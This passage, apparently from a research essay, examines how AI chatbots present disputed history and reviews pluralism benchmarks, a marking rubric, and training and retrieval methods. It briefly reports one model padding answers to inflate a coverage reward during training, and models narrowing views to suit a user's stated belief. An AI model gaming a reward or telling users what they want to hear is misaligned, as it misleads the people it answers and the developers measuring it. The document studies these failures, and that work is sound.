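Pupils in Northern Ireland worked with sources and still kept what suited them, so documents alone don't prevent selective reading. Arguing with someone who holds an opposing view may help. *Collaborative, Multi-perspective Historical Writing* (Ben-David Kolikant and Pollack, 2019) describes 26 groups of Jewish and Arab pupils who used conflicting texts to investigate a 1922 British policy statement on Palestine. In 85% of the groups, pupils argued online and looked for flaws in each other's accounts. In 16 groups, a successful criticism made pupils re-evaluate their position, and 15 of those groups then wrote an account that everyone accepted. The joint accounts kept both sides' themes distinct, and no pupil abandoned the narrative they had started with.

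This study also had no comparison group, and its pupils came from selective schools. But the argument exposed each account to someone with a motive to find its mistakes, which courtesy had not done for Yakov and Miyada. A person alone with a chatbot has no such opponent, so the chatbot's answer must include the weaknesses of each account. Suppose someone asks why the Palestinians left in 1948. Both sample answers are invented.

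> Israelis say that Arab leaders told the Palestinians to leave. Palestinians say that Israeli forces expelled them.

> Israeli forces expelled the people of some towns, including Lydda, for which the written order survives. Many others fled the fighting. Some local Arab commanders told villagers to leave, but historians have found no general order from Arab governments. Historians still disagree about how far Israeli leaders planned the expulsions.

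The first answer presents two accounts without giving the reader a reason to prefer either, so she can keep believing the one she already believed. It also presents each people as having a single opinion. The second answer checks both accounts against the same evidence and leaves open only what historians still dispute.

The classroom studies weakly support the second answer. Goldberg's pupils agreed most often after comparing sources, but only the two narratives made Arab pupils more interested in the other side. An answer that goes straight to the evidence may therefore do less to encourage that interest, though explaining why each account matters to the people who hold it could help. McCully cautions that evidence on how this kind of teaching affects pupils is limited, and the pupils in these studies did much of the comparing themselves, with a teacher's help. Reading a model's comparison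 takes far less effort and may have less effect. If a student has time, the model could give her the order from Lydda and the claim about Arab governments, and ask what evidence she would need before believing each one.

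## How can the behaviour be measured, and what improves it?

Of the two sample answers about why the Palestinians left in 1948, the longer one is better because it checks both accounts against the evidence. A developer who wants a model to answer that way needs a score that can tell the two apart. Counting viewpoints won't do it, since both answers mention the Israeli and the Palestinian account. A useful score has to cover four things:

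- whether the answer includes the accounts that have serious evidence behind them
- whether it states each account fairly
- whether it gives each account the standing that the evidence supports
- whether it says where the accounts come from and compares them.

Most published tests measure only one or two of these.

### Counting the views an answer covers

The best-developed measure comes from research on Overton pluralism, the aim that one answer should set out the range of reasonable views on a question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from matching a population, where a model gives each answer as often as people in that population would. Matching a population would suit history badly, because each user would still get a single account.

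If W(x) is the set of reasonable views on a question x, and M(x) is the model's answer, then

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) · Σ 1[y ∈ M(x)]

where the sum runs over every view y in W(x), and the bracket is 1 if the answer represents that view and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is therefore the share of reasonable views that the answer represents. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions.

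*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula in OvertonBench, a benchmark built from the judgements of 1,208 Americans. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covered a view if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

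The algorithm found six views on gun control. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which weights each view by its number of supporters, would score that answer 0.66.

Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. Developers have since replaced all eight models. Even if a view counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it, the score would be only 0.69.

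The ranking depended heavily on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the 15 political questions and first on the 45 about values and everyday life, while o4-mini came first on politics and near the bottom on the rest. None of the 60 questions is about a disputed historical event (the closest asks whether society is better than in the past), so a good score on either set is a weak guide to how a model handles history.

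Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. On this evidence, an LLM judge can't yet replace human raters.

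### Why coverage rewards false balance

People who hold a view are good judges of whether an answer represents it fairly, but it is harder to decide which views belong in W(x). The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition is close to Bailey's behavioural criterion, under which the existence of Holocaust deniers makes the Holocaust controversial. OvertonBench relies on this condition in practice, because it takes its views from people's votes. Popular agreement is a suitable test for questions like "Do you believe in God?" but not for whether a massacre happened.

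Suppose 90% of survey participants accept that Japanese troops massacred people at Nanjing, and 10% think the massacre is a fabrication. An accurate answer would represent only one of the two views, so its coverage would be 0.5. An answer that treated both as respectable could score 1. Weighting the views by popularity would raise the accurate answer's score to 0.9, but the falsely balanced answer could still score higher.

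In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that coverage must be paired with validity. Otherwise a model can look more pluralistic "simply by generating more views, including unsupported ones". They define validity as the share of the views in an answer that also appear in a reference set:

Validity = (views in both the answer and the reference set) / (views in the answer)

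Suppose that historians supply a reference set of three estimates for the Nanjing death toll: about 300,000, up to 200,000, and tens of thousands.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only 300,000 | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Gives all three estimates | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Gives all three and adds that the massacre may be a fabrication | 3/3 | 3/4 |

Low coverage now indicates flattening, and low validity indicates that the answer includes an unsupported view. But this works only because historians wrote the reference set. If the set came from a public survey that included deniers, the last answer would get full marks for coverage and validity, and the good answer's coverage would fall to 3/4. Wu and Bodhwani recognise that the result depends on who proposes the views and who judges them defensible. They also found that the Overton studies meeting their criteria all treated the population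 as a whole, without comparing countries or groups. For Nanjing, surveys in China and Japan would probably produce different sets.

Neither measure captures whether an answer conveys how well supported each account is. An answer could include every supported account and no others, yet present a weakly supported one as confidently as a strongly supported one.

Counting views is also error-prone. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify concessions, the points a writer grants to the other side. A judge with this weakness could misread a good answer on the Soviet famine that concedes the harvests were poor before explaining what the government did. Replacing the count with a general grade for false balance may not help. When *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) graded answers on scientific topics from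 0 to 3, nearly all the false-balance scores were near the bottom of the scale. A finer measure showed that one model roughly tripled its use of language asserting a consensus when the user sounded sceptical.

### Comparing every claim with every source

When a model has documents to work from, a test can check its answer against each of them. Older measures typically count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It then calculates the share of claims that have documents on both sides, and the average share of contradicting documents. Lower scores are meant to be better.

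For example, four of the six texts from the period support the claim "the colonists fired first at Lexington" and two contradict it, so the claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 2/6. A model that states the claim as fact would rightly lose marks.

However, the measure treats all documents as equally reliable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a search returned nine sound pages on the Holocaust and one by a denier, the plain statement that the Holocaust happened would count as conflicted, and the model could improve its score by expressing doubt about it. The measure may also penalise attribution. An answer such as "the militiamen swore that the British fired first, while Barker wrote that the colonists did" may lose marks for both halves, although a historian would want that sentence.

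*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) goes further for summaries, assuming that all the sources are equally valid and rewarding answers that draw on them evenly. For the Lexington texts, this would mean giving Howard Fast's novel as much weight as an eyewitness's diary.

### Arguing the same issue from both sides

Another kind of test gives a model two requests that assume opposite positions and compares the answers. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, made about 115,000 such pairs from Wikipedia sections on controversies. Each prompt starts with "Explain why" and asks the model to support one side. An LLM judge rates the two answers from −2, for complete disagreement with each other, to 2, for complete agreement. Two refusals count as 2, and a single refusal counts as 0. The final score is

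100 × (average rating + 2) / 4

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, GPT-5 scored 26.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6. All three models are now out of date. Refusals explain much of Haiku's lead, since about 30 of its points came from pairs in which it refused at least one request. It refused both requests in 15.1% of pairs, which added 15.1 points, and one request in 30.4%, which added 15.2.

Only 4.75% of the issues are classed as history, but the method is easy to apply to a historical dispute. Suppose that one prompt asks a model to explain why the Soviet famine was a genocide, and the other asks why it was not. An ideal judge would score these responses as follows:

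| What the model does both times | Score |
|---|---|
| Explains that historians disagree about Stalin's intent | 100 |
| Insists that there was no famine | 100 |
| Refuses to answer | 100 |
| Argues persuasively for whichever side the prompt requests | 0 |

VAL-Bench can show that a model's position depends on the wording of the request, but not whether the position is true. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score high while holding values that many people find undesirable. Anthropic's even-handedness test, by contrast, would give a high score to equally persuasive arguments for opposing positions. To improve on both tests, a developer must first decide when a model should write a one-sided argument on request.

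Paired prompts are most useful for finding out whether a model tells people what they want to hear. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026), models covered fewer of the views in a set of crowd responses when the user had revealed a belief. An audit of disputed history could test for this by asking about the Nanjing death toll once neutrally, once as someone who believes the Chinese figure, and once as someone who doubts it.

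### Marking an answer as a historian would

A rubric based on sourcing, contextualisation and corroboration can check more than the number of accounts an answer presents. The rubric below is an illustration, not a published test, and its marks depend on judgement.

Someone who knows the evidence first lists the main claims that an answer should deal with, and classes each as settled, probable or open. The marker then gives up to four marks for each claim:

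- Corroboration, 0 to 2 marks. Two if the answer is as confident about the claim as the independent evidence allows, one if it is somewhat too sure or too doubtful, and none if it omits the claim or gets it wrong.
- Sourcing, 0 or 1. One if the answer uses what it says about the witnesses to judge their testimony. Just naming them earns nothing.
- Contextualisation, 0 or 1. One if the answer explains how the circumstances of the time affect what we should make of the testimony.

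Settled claims need only the corroboration marks, since readers don't need a witness for every plain fact. An answer also loses a mark for each unsupported claim it adds and presents as credible.

Suppose that a user asks what happened at Lexington and who fired first. Here are two invented answers.

> Answer A: The colonial militiamen swore that the British fired first, while a British officer who was there wrote that the colonists did. What happened on the green remains a mystery.

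> Answer B: British soldiers killed eight colonists. They probably fired without orders, as two of their own officers said. Nobody knows who fired first. The militiamen, whose backs were turned, swore that it was the British. A British major blamed the colonists, but he did not see their shots. Each side wanted to be seen as the injured party.

Both answers include both accounts of the first shot and no others, so each has a coverage of 2/2 and a validity of 2/2. The rubric separates them:

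| Claim | Standing | Marks available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British soldiers killed about eight colonists | Settled | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The soldiers fired without orders | Probable | 4 | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Which side fired first | Open | 4 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Answer A is right that the first shot is uncertain, but it extends the doubt to everything else. It mentions that the officer was there without using this to assess his account, so it gets no mark for sourcing. Answer B loses one mark because it doesn't explain why British officers had little to gain from such an admission.

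The rubric favours longer answers, which would be unfair to a model asked for two sentences. In that case, a marker could count only the corroboration marks, which would give Answer A two out of six and Answer B six out of six. No sensible change to the weights would put Answer A ahead. But changing the weights might well reverse the order of two answers of similar quality, so a small difference in marks would mean little.

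The rubric can't check a claim its writer didn't think to list. If the writer had listed only the question of who fired first, Answer A would score two out of four instead of two out of ten, even though it never mentions the killings.

### Who writes the reference narratives?

Ortu and colleagues wrote the reference narratives for their 500 events themselves. They admit that their choice of what to treat as the core of an event affects every score for it. Most of their source material was in English or from Western academic literature, and seven countries account for 84.2% of the entries. They left out some well-known cases, such as Turkey, because the dataset already covered genocide denial. Using an LLM judge that agrees well with human raters doesn't solve these problems, because the judge can consistently apply a poor reference narrative.

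They released every pair of narratives so that people could challenge them. They also suggest that experts add notes on uncertainty or further competing accounts. This would be easier with a list of claims than with a single narrative, because a historian could correct one line without rewriting the whole account.

Several historians should independently judge how settled each claim is, and the benchmark should keep their disagreements. In a hypothetical example, ten historians vote on three claims about the Soviet famine.

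| Claim | Supported | Open | Unsupported | How to mark a model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy was a major cause | 10 | 0 | 0 | It should state this as fact |
| Stalin intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group | 5 | 2 | 3 | It should give both sides |
| At least seven million people died in Ukraine | 0 | 1 | 9 | It should not offer this as a rival estimate |

If the benchmark kept only the most common vote, it would treat Stalin's intent as established and penalise an answer that called it disputed. Wu and Bodhwani describe perspectivist language research, which keeps individual judgements for this reason.

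Some disagreement among raters is error. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their measure disagreed with the official label, and attributed 28 of the disagreements to a faulty label. Historians should therefore give a reason and a definition with each vote. Two people who disagree about the Nanjing death toll may only be using different boundaries for the city, in which case the benchmark could list two claims that they both accept.

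Combining votes can also hide who disagrees. Wu and Bodhwani show with a hypothetical case that a model can match an overall average while getting every group wrong. Suppose 80% of genocide scholars and 20% of historians of the Soviet Union call the famine a genocide, and the panel has equal numbers of each. An answer that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall figure of 50%. The benchmark should therefore record each rater's field and, for some disputes, the country where they work.

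The panel has to be varied for the same reason that Tucker's test of a consensus requires variety. Ten leading historians of Reconstruction in 1910 might all have accepted the Dunning School's account, and a benchmark based on their votes would have marked Du Bois's account wrong.

All this takes a lot of expert time. The historians who worked with Gao and colleagues wrote an average of 27 marking criteria for each question. A benchmark that kept the votes could include the contested questions they discarded, though perhaps for dozens of events instead of hundreds.

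### Training for several views

One early way to include more viewpoints in answers was to combine models. Modular Pluralism, proposed in 2024, has a main model work with several smaller ones, each trained on writing from a different community. In one arrangement, another model summarises their output. Every answer requires running several models, and the summary can't restore a view missing from their output. If developers built such a system from national newspapers, it might present each government's account of a war but leave out historians' accounts.

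Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to do the job. They started from a large set of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, removed duplicates, and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They trained the model first on examples and then by trial and error, using a reward of roughly this form:

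reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a small bonus for format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, according to a program that compares the meaning of sentences. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat one another.

The table compares the trained model with others, using Fu and colleagues' own test and an adapted version of OvertonBench with an LLM judge.

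| System | Own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and given no such prompt | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped this small model, but its advantage over GPT-5.4 disappeared on OvertonBench. This suggests that some of the gain on the paper's own test came from learning the kind of perspective in the training data.

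The uniqueness reward was necessary because, without it, a smaller model padded its answers to raise its coverage, and they kept getting longer during training. But when uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward has no term for validity. Suppose a question has five reference perspectives and an answer gives four of them without repetition. The reward is then 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.5, leaving out the format bonus and ignoring the steps in which Fu and colleagues award the points. If the model adds a distinct fifth perspective, the reward rises to 1.8 if it matches the list and stays at 1.5 if it doesn't. A distinct extra view can therefore raise the reward but not lower it. This encourages false balance, whereas a checker that gives a point only for the one name in an answer key encourages flattening.

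Fu and colleagues tested their method on social situations and opinion questions, not on history. A model trained this way might give a fuller account of why historians disagree about Stalin's intent, but it might also offer several perspectives on whether the Nanjing massacre happened. An obvious change to try would be subtracting points for views that a panel of historians had marked as unsupported.

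### Prompts and retrieved sources

Asking a model for several views is easier than training it to give them, but the results are mixed. In Fu and colleagues' test, an explicit request raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 27.3. Liu and colleagues found much less improvement when three models wrote reports from conflicting web pages. An instruction to be cautious and consider all perspectives reduced GPT-5.4-Mini's share of conflicted claims only from 51.3% to 50.4%. More detailed instructions made Qwen3-32B worse, raising its share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure may partly explain this, since those instructions told the models to attribute information to its sources, which can increase the number of conflicted claims.

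Asking models to point out disagreements could also encourage them to report ones that don't exist. The models in Nachshoni and colleagues' study sometimes did this even without being asked. A better prompt for history would ask the model to decide which claims the evidence settles before it describes any dispute.

Preference tuning may already bring some improvement. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned and prompted models give longer answers that combine information the original model would have spread across several shorter ones. If that holds for history, a tuned model that gives everyone nearly the same answer may still be better at mentioning rival accounts than it was before tuning.

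Developers can also change which documents the model sees. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a system that balances search results by the position they take. It also tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally and to report disagreement if the question is "genuinely contested". That condition is essential because, without it, the system would have to return as many pages by Holocaust deniers as by historians for a search about Auschwitz.

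Liu and colleagues gave models a report of the conflicts in their first answers before asking them to answer again. On the misconceptions test TruthfulQA, the report raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that encouraged attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. The gain for GPT-4.1-mini was only about one point.

The feedback occasionally made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages stated otherwise. Schuster and colleagues found the same weakness when repeated text outweighed a better source. Having a model judge how trustworthy the documents were before it answered again added less than 0.2 points.

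Neither of these retrieval methods was designed for historical disputes, and the retrieval Gao and colleagues tried on history questions gave no consistent benefit. For Lexington, a search system could do more by finding the militiamen's statement, Barker's diary and Lister's narrative than by finding equal numbers of modern pages for each side. It would have to group pages by the witness they ultimately rely on, so that a hundred retellings of Warren's letter counted as one source.
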